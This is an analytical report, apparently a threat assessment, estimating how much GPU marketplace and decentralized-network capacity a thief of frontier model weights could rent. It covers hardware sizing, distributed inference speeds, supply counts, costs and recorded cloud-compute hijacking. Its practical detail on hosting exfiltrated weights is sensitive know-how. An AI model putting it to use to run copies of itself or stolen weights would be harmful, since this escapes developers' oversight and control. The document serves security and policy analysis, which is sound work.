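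Open-weight models show that a capable model can be much larger or much smaller than the example. Tom's Hardware lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, at 320 billion. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 on Artificial Analysis's general index, against 38 for the preview of Large 4.

The next table scales the example to two and five times its size. The probable file sizes assume the same ratio of actual size to the formula's result as for Large 4.

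| Total parameters | 4-bit weights by formula | Probable 4-bit file | Smallest eight-GPU server that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 610 GB | H200 (1,128 GB); H100 (640 GB) only barely |
| 2.1 trillion | 1,050 GB | 1,220 GB | B200 (1,430 GB) |
| 5.25 trillion | 2,625 GB | 3,050 GB | Too large even for B300 (about 2,300 GB) |

If the model were twice the size, a thief would still need only one server, but it would have to be one of the newest. A model five times the size would need at least two B300 servers or three H200 servers, connected by a very fast network. That means renting a cluster, which Vast.ai offers only on request. Compressing this larger model to 2 bits would shrink it to between 1,500 and 1,900 GB, which would fit on one B300 server, but with the same unmeasured loss of quality.

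Speed depends on the number of active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion, about twice as many as Large 4, so its maximum speed for a single conversation on the same hardware would be about half as fast. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters despite its larger total, so its maximum speed would be about the same as Large 4's.

### What counts as a usable node

For a model of about a trillion parameters, a usable node is one server with at least 700 GB of GPU memory and fast links between its GPUs. The 700 GB covers 610 GB for the 4-bit file, about 25 GB for overhead and 65 GB for the cache. It is close to the 715 GB on the four B200s that Mistral asks for. Servers with eight H200s, eight B200s or four B200s qualify.

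A server with eight 80 GB GPUs, such as A100s or H100s, is a borderline case. It can run a model the size of Large 3 at 4 bits, and it could run Large 4 if someone compressed the file closer to the theoretical 525 GB. Only the developers know which closed models are small enough to run on these servers, so a count of available hardware should list the servers separately from larger ones. Gaming machines are far less capable than either group. Eight RTX 5090 cards have 256 GB in total, less than half of what the 4-bit weights of Large 4 require, and they lack the fast direct links that join data-center GPUs.

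## Can one model be run across many owners' machines?

Yes, but over ordinary internet connections a single conversation usually runs very slowly, and one machine going offline can interrupt it. No gaming PC can hold a frontier model in GPU memory, but software can split the model across many PCs, with each storing and running one part. How well this works depends mainly on how often the PCs have to exchange data and how long each exchange takes.

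### Two ways to split a model

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weights across GPUs. Each GPU computes a partial result and exchanges it with the others before the next layer can start. These exchanges take microseconds inside a server. Mistral Large 3 has 61 layers, so if each layer needed just one exchange and each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, generating a single token would take about three seconds.

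Pipeline parallelism instead gives each machine a block of successive layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the result to the next. The last machine produces a token and sends it back to the first, which starts on the next token. For each token, data crosses the network once per machine rather than at every layer. At Large 3's hidden size of 7,168 and two bytes per number, a message is about 14 KB, which a 20 Mbps home connection can send in about 6 milliseconds. Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a technical preview from a company that builds decentralized AI systems, concludes that only pipeline parallelism is practical for very large models on consumer hardware over public networks.

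Decentralized training is a different problem from inference because the machines can work alone for long periods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that the machines that trained a model called INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Inference has to pass through every machine in the chain for each token.

### How long a token takes

For one conversation, the delay is a simple sum:

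time per token = compute time of every stage + network delay of every hop

Prime Intellect gives the example of a model split into two stages, each a block of layers on one machine, with a delay of 100 milliseconds between them. Each token takes at least 0.2 seconds, so the two machines can't generate more than five tokens a second, however fast their GPUs are.

At the 525 GB calculated earlier, Mistral Large 4 needs at least 22 cards with 24 GB of memory each, such as the RTX 4090. If each of the 22 hops, including the return to the first machine, takes 50 milliseconds, the network delay is 1.1 seconds per token. Computing adds only about 26 milliseconds, because the cards together read about 26 GB of active weights per token at roughly 1 TB per second. The chain therefore produces slightly less than one token a second. At that rate, 100,000 tokens, which an agent could easily use on a long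 task, take about 30 hours.

That calculation is generous, since it leaves no memory for the cache and the real 4-bit file is about 610 GB. If each card held 20 GB of weights, the chain would need 31 cards and 100,000 tokens would take about 43 hours. Poor software can make it slower still. The payments company Block develops an open-source program for pooling GPUs, and its *Mesh LLM* describes how engineers cut network round trips per token from 558 to 8. At 50 milliseconds each, 558 round trips would take 28 seconds per token.

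As on a single server, batching raises total output but doesn't speed up any one conversation. A chain that processed 32 conversations in each pass could approach 30 tokens a second in total, but each user would still wait more than a second for the next token. The gain also depends on bandwidth. The message between machines would grow to about 460 KB, which would take 0.18 seconds to send at 20 Mbps. Over 22 hops, this would add four seconds to every pass and cut total output to around 6 tokens a second.

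Splitting the batch into smaller groups can recover some of this loss, because a GPU can compute one group while another group's data is in transit. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting raised throughput by 39.5% at 20 Mbps but gave no benefit at 500 Mbps or above. Prime Intellect argued that splitting gains nothing in inference, but its calculation assumed no network delay.

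### Petals and its successors

*Petals* (2022) showed early on that volunteers could run a large model together. The user's computer finds a chain of servers that together hold all the model's layers, and each server keeps its part of the key-value cache until the session ends.

In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) tested Petals with BLOOM, an open model of 176 billion parameters. BLOOM generated 0.83 tokens a second on 14 small servers in Europe and North America, some in people's homes and some in university labs. They also ran it on three A100 servers under controlled network conditions. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gbps to 100 Mbps only lowered the speed from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 lowered it further, to 1.23, adding 0.21 seconds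 per token. The delay formula gives a similar figure of 0.2 seconds, because each token makes four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, including those from and to the user's computer.

Borzunov and colleagues compared Petals with offloading, in which one GPU repeatedly loads weights from the computer's ordinary memory. Petals was more than ten times as fast as the offloading they measured. But BLOOM uses all its weights for every token, while Large 4 uses only about 26 GB of them. One GPU could load 26 GB in about 0.8 seconds at 31.5 GB per second, the best-case rate they assumed. That is slightly less than the 1.1 seconds that network delays add for the 22-card chain. For a large mixture-of-experts model, a single computer with enough ordinary memory might therefore do as well as two dozen scattered gaming PCs.

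Later researchers have tried to reduce the delay by choosing more carefully which machine holds which layers. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) described this problem as still open in some respects. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each copy of the model within one region and uses as few stages as possible, because an extra hop usually adds more time than the extra GPU saves. The paper calls its machines volunteer nodes, but the ones in its tests were in data centers, only 10 milliseconds apart on average.

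Chen and colleagues measured the effect of real distance, using the Petals software on three RTX 5090 machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Communication took 57% of inference time, compared with 18% in a data center. They ran most tests of their own system, BloomBee, inside one cluster with limited bandwidth, which does not reproduce the delay between distant machines. They intend BloomBee for offline work, where nobody is waiting for an answer.

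The fastest reported results for a very large model come from *Shard*, by the independent developer leyten. *Shard* describes running the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 in June 2026 on six 96 GB workstation GPUs spread across the United States, with a seventh machine coordinating them. The developer publishes a record of each run so that others can check it, but the speeds are self-reported.

| Reported by | Model | Machines | Network | Output |
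|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borzunov and colleagues, measured | BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 14 small servers on two continents | 100 to 1,000 Mbps | 0.83 tokens a second, one conversation |
| Tong and colleagues, measured | Qwen3-32B | Five RTX 5090 and two RTX 4090 machines in separate data centers | 10 ms average delay | Up to 0.43 requests a second; no token rate given |
| Chen and colleagues, measured | LLaMA-30B | Three RTX 5090 machines in one cluster | Limited to 20 Mbps | 67 tokens a second in total, batch of 32 |
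| leyten, claimed | GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | Six 96 GB GPUs and a coordinator | 22 to 75 ms round trips | About 30 tokens a second |
| leyten, claimed | gpt-oss-120B | Three RTX 4090 machines and a coordinator | 102 ms around the chain | About 40 tokens a second |

Companies have also announced services without publishing comparable tests. A few weeks after the preview, Prime Intellect put its system into production to generate synthetic data in bulk. Far Labs claims a delay of 100 milliseconds or less for models split across home computers, but Tom's Hardware says the company's figures will remain unsubstantiated until the network operates at scale.

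Mesh LLM avoids splitting a model that one machine can hold, and excludes machines with a round trip of more than 80 milliseconds from any split. For mixture-of-experts models, it instead gives each machine the shared parts of the model, the most important experts and some of the rest. Each machine then answers requests alone, so no data crosses the network between layers. But each machine lacks some experts, and Block gives no figures for the quality lost when the router can't choose one of them. The shared parts and selected experts must also fit on one machine, which would be difficult for a trillion-parameter model and a 24 GB card.

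### Speculative decoding

The main remedy for network delay is speculative decoding. A small draft model, running on one machine, guesses the next several tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one trip around the chain and keeps those before the first one that differs from its own choice. If it accepts four tokens per trip, the network delay per token falls to about a quarter. The 22-card chain would then need just under 8 hours for 100,000 tokens, instead of 30.

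In *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached about four accepted tokens per trip with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and sped it up by as much as 2.6 times. They expect the greatest benefit with three to eight machines. But they tested models that fit on a single GPU, over 100 Gbps data-center links, so their results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would perform over home connections. Some of the speedup came from checking seemingly unimportant tokens less strictly, so the output did not exactly match what the large model would have written.

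Speculative decoding by itself did little for Shard, raising its speed on GLM-5.2 from 1.87 to 1.99 tokens a second. A shorter return route brought it to 2.94. The large gain, to 16.6, came when the developer kept many guesses in transit at once, sending new ones into the chain before the results of earlier ones came back. A faster draft model then brought it to about 30. Sending guesses ahead works only while the guesses are good, because an early mistake makes the later ones worthless.

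Guessing also increases the amount of data, since every guessed token has to travel between machines. Chen and colleagues derive the bandwidth at which speculation starts to pay. Leaving out the time for computing and drafting, their formula becomes:

break-even bandwidth = conversations × (guessed − accepted tokens) × bytes per token ÷ ((accepted tokens − 1) × delay per hop)

With 16 guesses, four accepted tokens, 14 KB per token and a 50-millisecond delay, one conversation needs about 9 Mbps, which most home connections can handle. A batch of 32 conversations needs about 290 Mbps. On slow links, a user must therefore choose between faster individual conversations and more total output. BloomBee turned speculation off at 500 Mbps and below in its main tests with batches, though the short distances inside the test cluster left little delay for speculation to reduce.

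The draft model must also predict the large model's output well. Shard's developer paired a large GLM model with a small one from the same family. A thief who had stolen only the large model would need to find or train a suitable draft model. Guesses are more accurate when the text is predictable, as computer code often is. Block reports that Mesh LLM's large models accept 75% of guesses on code, but this raised throughput by only 38%.

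### When a machine drops out

A chain works only while every machine in it works. If each machine is available with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n machines is available with probability pⁿ. If each is available 95% of the time, a chain of 22 machines is available only 32% of the time. Even if each of the 22 had a 1% chance of dropping out in any hour, a 30-hour job would be interrupted about seven times on average.

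Spare copies help a great deal but double the hardware, to 44 cards. With two machines for every stage, each available 95% of the time, the chance that at least one copy of every stage is working rises to about 95%. The spares need their weights loaded in advance, because sending 24 GB to a new machine takes about half an hour at 100 Mbps. The real figure would be lower if failures coincided, as they may when many owners want to play games in the evening.

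When a machine drops out, the network also loses its part of the key-value cache. Borzunov and colleagues solved this by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it had sent to each stage, so a replacement server can rebuild the lost cache without repeating the work of the other stages. They tested this on a small version of BLOOM with four stages, generating 1,024 tokens. When one message in a thousand failed, their method produced 7.76 tokens a second, compared with 0.48 when starting again after each failure. When one in a hundred failed, their method produced 2.17 tokens a second, while restarting didn't finish within an hour.

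Recovery still takes time for a long conversation. At 14 KB per token, rebuilding one stage after 64,000 tokens means sending about 920 MB, which takes over a minute at 100 Mbps and six minutes at 20 Mbps. Parallax can reassign layers when machines leave, but Shard's developer still lists fault tolerance as future work, so Shard's reported speeds come from runs in which all the machines stayed online, not from an open network where owners come and go.

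### Which scattered machines count

Scattered 24 GB cards should not count as usable capacity for conversation or for agents, which have to finish one step before starting the next. They could do non-urgent bulk work, such as summarizing a large collection of documents, but very inefficiently. At 30 tokens a second each, about 170 chains, or more than 3,700 cards, would match the roughly 5,000 tokens a second estimated earlier for Large 3 on one eight-H200 server. A thief who could rent that server would have little reason to assemble the cards.

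Two larger machines, such as eight-H100 servers, could each hold half of Large 4's 610 GB file with ample memory left for the cache. Network delay would limit one conversation to 10 tokens a second at 50 milliseconds per hop, or 50 tokens a second at the 10 milliseconds between Parallax's data centers. Servers that are borderline on their own should therefore be counted in pairs, even if they belong to different owners. Pipeline parallelism would also let a few H200 or B200 servers in separate data centers run a model too big for any one of them, though more slowly than a proper cluster would.

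Workstation GPUs with 96 GB fall in between. Eight of them could hold Large 4, and at 50 milliseconds per hop they would produce at most 2.5 tokens a second without speculation. If others can reproduce Shard's results, small groups of these machines would also become usable for interactive work. Kryś and colleagues warn that fully peer-to-peer inference could leave authorities with no obvious place to intervene. For now, though, the most productive options depend on servers that a thief would have to rent from someone.

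## How much suitable hardware do these networks have?

On a typical day in late 2026, GPU marketplaces and decentralized networks probably have enough unrented hardware for about 25 copies of a trillion-parameter model. This estimate is uncertain because few platforms publish how many suitable GPUs they have unrented, and the true number could be as low as four or well above 100. Some platforms advertise hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but many of those are gaming cards, are already rented, or appear only in figures that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

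Only some of the GPUs that a network advertises are in usable nodes. Some are offline. Of those online, only some are data-center chips, and only some of those are in servers with at least 700 GB of GPU memory. Other customers are already using many of those servers.

### From advertised GPUs to usable nodes

On November 22, 2026, Vast.ai claimed more than 20,000 GPUs of at least 68 types on its home page, *Agent-Ready AI Infrastructure*. The page doesn't break the total down by type. Vast.ai updates a breakdown every five minutes, but only hosts can see it, according to the company's *GPU Market Metrics*. Some hosts presumably have very large servers, because Vast.ai offers a ready-made setup for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on eight B300s.

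The best public proxy for Vast.ai's supply comes from a competitor, the cloud company Thunder Compute, which checked Vast.ai's listings daily. Peterson (2026) reports the results in *Vast.ai Alternatives (November 2026)*. Between October 3 and November 3, an average of five verified hosts in the United States and Canada listed H200s, two listed B200s, two listed 80 GB A100s, and one listed H100s, compared with 26 for the RTX 5090 gaming card. Thunder Compute has an interest in making Vast.ai look short of good hardware, and its checks left out unverified hosts and the rest of the world. They also counted hosts rather than GPUs, so a host with one spare H200 counts the same as a host with ten full servers.

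Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, counted 10 offers for the H100 SXM and 20 for the A100 SXM on Vast.ai on May 31, 2026. SXM is the version that fits into servers with fast links between GPUs. Basu also found exactly 64 offers for each of three gaming cards, which suggests that the search stopped at 64 results. The H100 and A100 counts are well below that limit, so they are probably complete. However, an offer may cover a single GPU or a whole server.

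Akash has far fewer GPUs, and the number seems to have fallen. Its *Akash Network Providers* page showed 645 on November 21, 2024, with 427 in use. indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT*, an investment analysis from 2026, gives 249 in total, with 119 in use. Akash's review of 2025 claims more than 1,000 GPUs "deployed across the network", which may include machines that have since left. The same review puts the network's best daily revenue at just over $13,000, in February 2025. At Akash's November 2026 price, that would rent about 200 H100s for a day.

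Akash's better GPUs were hard to rent in late 2025. In *Akash Network*, part of SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX 2.0 review of 84 providers, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they tried and failed to rent an H100 or H200, then waited several hours for a bid on an RTX 4090 and never received one. Availability may have improved since then. On November 25, 2026, Akash's *GPU Rental Pricing* gave an average H100 price calculated from recent bids. But it listed the B200 and B300 without a price, and renters have to request access to them.

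In the same round of tests, Nanos, Nishball and Patel did find suitable machines at Hydra Host, a broker for data centers: servers with eight H200s available on demand in India, Washington and Japan, and one with eight H100s in Vietnam. But Hydra had no A100s, B200s or even RTX 3090s available. A platform can therefore have the right hardware but none available to rent on a particular day.

### Why advertised totals mislead

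The most disputed count was io.net's in 2024. The network was about to give free tokens to people who had connected GPUs, which gave people a reason to register fake ones. Ahmad Shadid, then its chief executive, said about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to join in a sudden spike, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Reports had put the network at over half a million nodes, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*. io.net's tests reduced that to 120,000 "verified" nodes, and then to about 12,000 GPUs that were real, active and able to work in clusters.

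The investor Martin Shkreli, who led the criticism, arrived at an even smaller number. Launchy's *IO.net Drama* reports his comparison of io.net's claims with its public pages: 564,000 GPUs in total, about 70,000 active, 11,000 listed and 320 available to rent. An io.net executive suggested that Shkreli might be planning a competing product. Even if his count was too low, io.net's own final figure was only about 2% of its initial total.

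There are now fewer fake GPUs, but registered GPUs still far outnumber working ones. Own Your Mind, a site that grades blockchain projects, reports that io.net has 327,000 registered GPUs, of which only about 6,720 are verified as active on a given day. If all of those were H200s in full eight-GPU servers, they would make 840 usable nodes. The real number must be far smaller because io.net accepts many kinds of GPU, but no public breakdown shows how much smaller.

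Even when a network's hardware is real, it may not be doing the work its promoters claim. Pearl is a blockchain whose miners earn tokens by multiplying large matrices, the basic operation in AI models, and its promoters said this mining would do useful AI work. Basu estimated that the network had the computing power of 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards and was doing no useful AI work. Pearl's software checks that a multiplication is correct but not that the numbers came from an AI model, so miners can use random numbers. Basu searched the most popular mining program for text that AI inference software normally contains and found none. The program also used less than 4 GB of GPU memory, which is too little for most useful language models.

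The preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed, and some of its figures conflict. For example, it values 0.01 of a token at $0.0076 in one place and $0.0021 in another. Basu acknowledges that a text search can miss disguised code. The main finding is still plausible, because useful work would slow mining and earn nothing extra.

Basu got the 320,000 figure by dividing the network's total speed by the speed of one RTX 3090, not by counting cards. Based on the midpoints of the speed ranges, the 8,012 machines in the sample were about twice as fast as a 3090 on average, so the real number may be closer to 160,000. Only 3.1% of the sample was as fast as an H100, and 0.5% as fast as an H200 or B200. Some of these could be several gaming cards listed as one machine with their combined speed.

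GPU.net, another marketplace, advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GPU.net* that every attempt to rent an H100 SXM or H200 SXM ended in a "Booking Error". The testers eventually got a server with one H100 PCIe, a version that plugs into an ordinary slot, and another with two L40S cards. The errors may have come from faulty software rather than missing hardware, but either way nobody could have rented a usable node there that day.

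Aethir claims the most hardware, but its revenue is small for that amount. Aethir (2026) reported more than 440,000 "GPU containers" in 94 countries and revenue of $127.8 million for 2025. An earlier Aethir post described a similar number, 435,000, as GPUs. The revenue comes to about three cents an hour per container if all of them were on offer all year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the lowest price for an H100 on a one-year contract was $1.70 an hour, in October 2025. At that price, Aethir's revenue would have rented about 8,600 H100s for the year, equal to 2% of the containers. The rest must have been idle, much cheaper than an H100, or only fractions of a GPU. Cheaper hardware would make sense, because Aethir began as a network for streaming video games.

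The following table shows how far each platform's figures go. A dash means that no figure is available.

| Platform and date | Advertised or registered GPUs | Online or in use | Data-center GPUs | Usable nodes free to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai, October–November 2026 | 20,000+ | – | – | No direct count; five hosts with H200s and two with B200s in the US and Canada |
| Akash, 2026 | 249 | 119 | – | None at a listed price |
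| io.net, undated | 327,000 | 6,720 | – | – |
| Aethir, 2025 | 440,000 containers | – | – | – |
| GPU.net, about late 2025 | 121,000 | – | – | None that testers could book |
| Hydra Host, about late 2025 | – | – | – | Eight-H200 servers in three locations |
| Salad, 2026 | – | 60,000+ a day | None | None |

Salad has the largest credible number of working GPUs in the table, 60,000 according to Tom's Hardware. But these are all scattered consumer cards, and three servers from Hydra Host are more useful to a thief.

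### Whose data centers hold the useful machines

Most of the useful hardware seems to be in ordinary companies' data centers. The H100 that Nanos and colleagues rented through GPU.net was in a Montreal data center run by NexGen Cloud, an established provider that also trades as Hyperstack. The two L40S cards were in a Sharon AI data center in Melbourne. Two machines are a tiny sample, but the test machine from Vast.ai also appeared to belong to a hosting company.

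An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, which is more than most household circuits can supply, and it needs constant cooling. It also costs far more than a gaming PC, so its owner usually wants the reliable power and fast connection of a data center. Vast.ai says its GPUs are in more than 40 data centers, but it doesn't say how many GPUs are in homes. In MPost's *Aethir’s Mark Rydon On The DePIN Boom*, Aethir co-founder Mark Rydon says the network's GPUs are in nearly 300 data centers, that Aethir doesn't own the hardware, and that its customers are mostly large AI companies.

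In October 2024, Vast.ai's chief executive said that some of the 109 GPU clusters on offer were in their owners' garages, according to Mok in *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming*. According to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Clore*, Clore.ai mostly connects renters with hobbyists and small cryptocurrency miners. Akash's Homenode program is adding gaming cards in people's homes. But garages with several H200 servers are probably rare.

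Suitable hardware is therefore much more concentrated than the number of hosts suggests. On Vast.ai, a handful of verified hosts offered nearly all the H200s and B200s that Thunder Compute found in the United States and Canada. A screening rule that applied to those hosts, or to the companies whose buildings they use, would cover most of the suitable machines there.

Concentration also leads to double counting. Peterson lists Hyperstack selling H100s directly for $2.50 an hour, while GPU.net was offering H100s for $2.15 and supplied one from Hyperstack's data center, so the same machine could appear in both companies' totals. The market for independent providers has a similar problem. viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026) lists 588 companies that offer GPU computing but confirms only 157 of them as direct operators from network evidence. At least some of the others probably resell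 other companies' machines.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates below use the same example as before, a model of about a trillion parameters at 4 bits. They cover marketplaces and decentralized networks, but not independent providers that sell directly to customers. Each usable node runs one copy.

The low estimate is about four nodes, assuming that half of the seven Vast.ai hosts with H200s or B200s have one full server free and that there is nothing suitable anywhere else.

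The middle estimate is based on each of the seven hosts having one whole server free. Doubling that for unverified hosts and other countries gives 14, and adding one for each of Hydra Host's three locations gives 17. Adding 50% for platforms without a usable count gives about 25. The most doubtful assumption is the number of whole servers free per host, since some hosts will have none and others may have several.

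The high estimate starts from total stock. Vast.ai's 20,000 GPUs and io.net's 6,720 active ones add up to 26,720. If 10% of them are H200s or better, all in full eight-GPU servers, there are 334 usable nodes. Akash claimed that its GPUs were in use 60% of the time in 2025. If the same rate applies to these nodes, 40% of them, or about 135, are free.

The 10% share is a deliberately generous assumption. If the share were 0.5%, as among Pearl's miners, the same 26,720 GPUs would make only 17 nodes, including those already in use. Miners prefer cheap cards, so a marketplace's share is probably higher than 0.5%, but this result makes the middle estimate look more realistic than the high one.

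The middle estimate uses the earlier speed of 5,000 tokens a second per node, which is based on NVIDIA's own claims. The low estimate halves that speed, and the high estimate doubles it, assuming that many of the nodes have faster B200s. Each node's estimated working time allows for repairs, hosts withdrawing their machines, and the hours it takes to load a 610 GB file onto another machine.

| | Low | Middle | High |
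|---|---|---|---|
| Usable nodes, or model copies | 4 | 25 | 135 |
| Tokens per second per node | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of time working | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Tokens per day | 0.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 105 billion |
| Simultaneous agents at 40 tokens a second | 175 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| Extra copies on pairs of borderline servers | 0 | 3 | 15 |

Tokens per day is the product of the first three rows and the 86,400 seconds in a day. The number of agents is the average output per second divided by 40. Agents often wait for a tool to finish, so more of them could share the same hardware if there were enough memory.

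There should be enough memory for the middle estimate. The model and 25 GB of overhead leave about 493 GB free on a server with eight H200s. With 125 agents running at once, each gets 3.9 GB for its cache, which is enough for about 56,000 tokens if the model compresses its cache as well as DeepSeek-V3 does. Agents that work on longer documents would each need more memory, so fewer could run at once.

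The last row counts servers with eight 80 GB GPUs. A pair of these servers can run the model. The middle figure is twice Thunder Compute's three hosts with H100s or 80 GB A100s, plus the one in Vietnam, which makes seven servers, or three pairs. The high figure assumes that all 30 offers Basu found were separate full servers with 80 GB GPUs. Both figures are optimistic, because the servers in a pair also need a fast enough connection to each other.

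Akash's own AI service provides a rough check on speed. It was handling about 5 billion tokens a day in 2026, according to index.vn's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally*. If the 119 GPUs in use on Akash did all of that work, every eight of them handled about 3,900 tokens a second. That makes the middle assumption of 5,000 look possible but doesn't confirm it, because the total probably includes text that the models read, which takes much less computing than writing. The service may also use smaller models or hardware beyond those 119 GPUs.

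The estimate depends heavily on the size of the stolen model. A model twice as large would need eight B200s or better, and only two of the seven Vast.ai hosts had B200s. The same steps, without Hydra Host's H200s, would give about six copies instead of 25. A model the size of Mistral Large 3 could run on a single server with eight 80 GB GPUs. Adding the three Vast.ai hosts with these GPUs and Hydra Host's server in Vietnam would raise the middle estimate to about 36.

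The number of free nodes can also change quickly. Basu found that the share of budget GPUs in use on Vast.ai rose from 57% to 94% after Pearl's launch in March 2026, leaving only 6% free. Data-center GPUs attracted fewer miners, but AI demand has directly reduced their availability. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that on-demand GPU capacity had sold out. When GPUs are this scarce, the low estimate would be more accurate.

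### What a copy costs to run

One copy costs roughly $12,000 to $28,000 a month at marketplace prices, depending on the hardware. Peterson gives a Vast.ai price of $2.40 an hour for each H100 in early November 2026. GPU Cost's *Vast.ai GPU rental pricing* (2026) has the most recent prices for the larger chips, which are June medians of $4.00 an hour for an H200 and $4.23 for a B200. The monthly costs in the table are these prices multiplied by the number of GPUs and by 730 hours.

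| Hardware for one copy | Per hour | 1 copy, per month | 10 copies, per month | 100 copies, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four B200s | $16.92 | $12,400 | $124,000 | $1.24 million |
| Eight H200s | $32.00 | $23,400 | $234,000 | $2.34 million |
| Eight B200s | $33.84 | $24,700 | $247,000 | $2.47 million |
| Two servers with eight H100s each | $38.40 | $28,000 | $280,000 | $2.80 million |

Four B200s are the cheapest option but have the least spare memory, so they can serve fewer conversations at once. At 5,000 tokens a second, a server with eight H200s produces a million tokens for about $1.80. These prices don't include data transfer, which Vast.ai's hosts charge for separately, or most of the storage that a 610 GB file needs.

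A server with eight H100s costs $19.20 an hour on Vast.ai and $21.84 at Akash's average price of $2.73 per GPU. Peterson lists higher prices at the larger cloud companies, with Lambda at $3.29 per GPU, Crusoe at $3.90 and CoreWeave at $6.16, so the same server would cost between $26 and $49 an hour. Renting from Vast.ai or Akash therefore saves a few thousand to about twenty thousand dollars a month per server. That is substantial for a student or a small company, but it might matter little to a government or a well-funded criminal group.

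Marketplace prices also vary a lot. Basu's median for an H100 SXM on Vast.ai was $4.18 an hour on May 31, while GPU Cost lists $1.93 for June. One possible reason is that customers take the cheapest machines first, so the remaining offers cost more when demand is high. Thunder Compute found that Vast.ai's prices typically moved by about 7% from one day to the next. The price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, to $2.35 an hour.

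The monthly cost of 100 copies is therefore largely theoretical. The middle estimate has only 25 nodes, and anyone renting them all would run out of cheap offers long before the last one. A customer who wanted 100 copies would have to approach several larger providers and probably sign contracts, which involve closer checks.

### How this compares with the rest of the market

Independent providers that sell directly have much more hardware than the marketplaces have available. QumulusAI, a small publicly traded provider, had revenue of $6.7 million in one quarter (Burke 2026, *QumulusAI Q2 FY 2026*). At $2.40 an hour, that would pay for about 1,300 H100s, or 160 servers, for the whole quarter. The company is moving away from marketplaces toward contracts in which customers pay whether or not they use the machines. If other providers do the same, the marketplaces will have fewer good servers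 even as the total supply grows.

Most of the hardware under such contracts isn't available to a new customer. But if a fifth of viabandwidth's 157 confirmed operators each had one usable node free, they would add about 31 nodes, more than the whole middle estimate for marketplaces and networks. Independent providers are therefore the largest gap in the estimate.

The marketplace supply is small compared with a few large clusters. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 8,192 H100s in one Indian cluster, about 4,000 GPUs of the same generation at SoftBank in Japan, and 1,760 H200s in Taiwan's Nano4. Nano4 alone has 220 eight-GPU servers, each large enough for the example model, compared with 135 in the high estimate. The 25 nodes in the middle estimate contain 200 GPUs, about 1.4% of the number in these three clusters. They are a much smaller share of the world's AI chips, since the three clusters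 hold only a small part of that stock.

Revenue gives a rough estimate of a large developer's output. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of more than $25 billion in early 2026, or about $68 million a day. If customers had spent all of that on output at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, Anthropic would have produced about 2.7 trillion tokens a day. The real number could be several times higher or lower, because customers also pay for subscriptions and for the text that models read, and prices differ between models. On this calculation, the middle estimate of 8.6 billion tokens a day is about 0.3% of Anthropic's output, and the high estimate is about 4%.

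## Who would host stolen weights there, and what would deter them?

The most likely customer is a criminal group or small company that wants a few copies of the model and has no suitable hardware. A large state has better options. A renter risks the machine's owner copying, using or reporting the weights. There appears to be no public case of anyone running stolen frontier weights on a GPU marketplace, so the best evidence about likely users comes from other misuse of AI computing.

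### Recorded misuse

Most recorded cases involve hijacked accounts, and the reports come from security firms and the press rather than court judgments. In May 2024, the security firm Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for using stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense, and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which covers the same research, reports bills of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total.

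In most of these cases, the criminals used the victim's paid access to a model that stayed on someone else's servers, without stealing any weights. Google's researchers found that one group often breaks into accounts while another pools the stolen access and sells it. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An attacker supplying Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. But Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked the keys.

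Some intruders have run models of their own on hijacked hardware, which is closer to what a weight thief would do. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, describes criminal and state-linked groups that break into companies' cloud servers and install AI models there. According to Google analyst John Hultquist, one was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. Expert Insights' *Hackers Exploit AWS Identity Controls to Hijack AI Tools and GPU Resources* describes an intruder in an Amazon cloud account who used the victim's AI services and then started a high-end GPU machine. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials. None of these accounts suggests that the intruders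 had stolen a closed model's weights.

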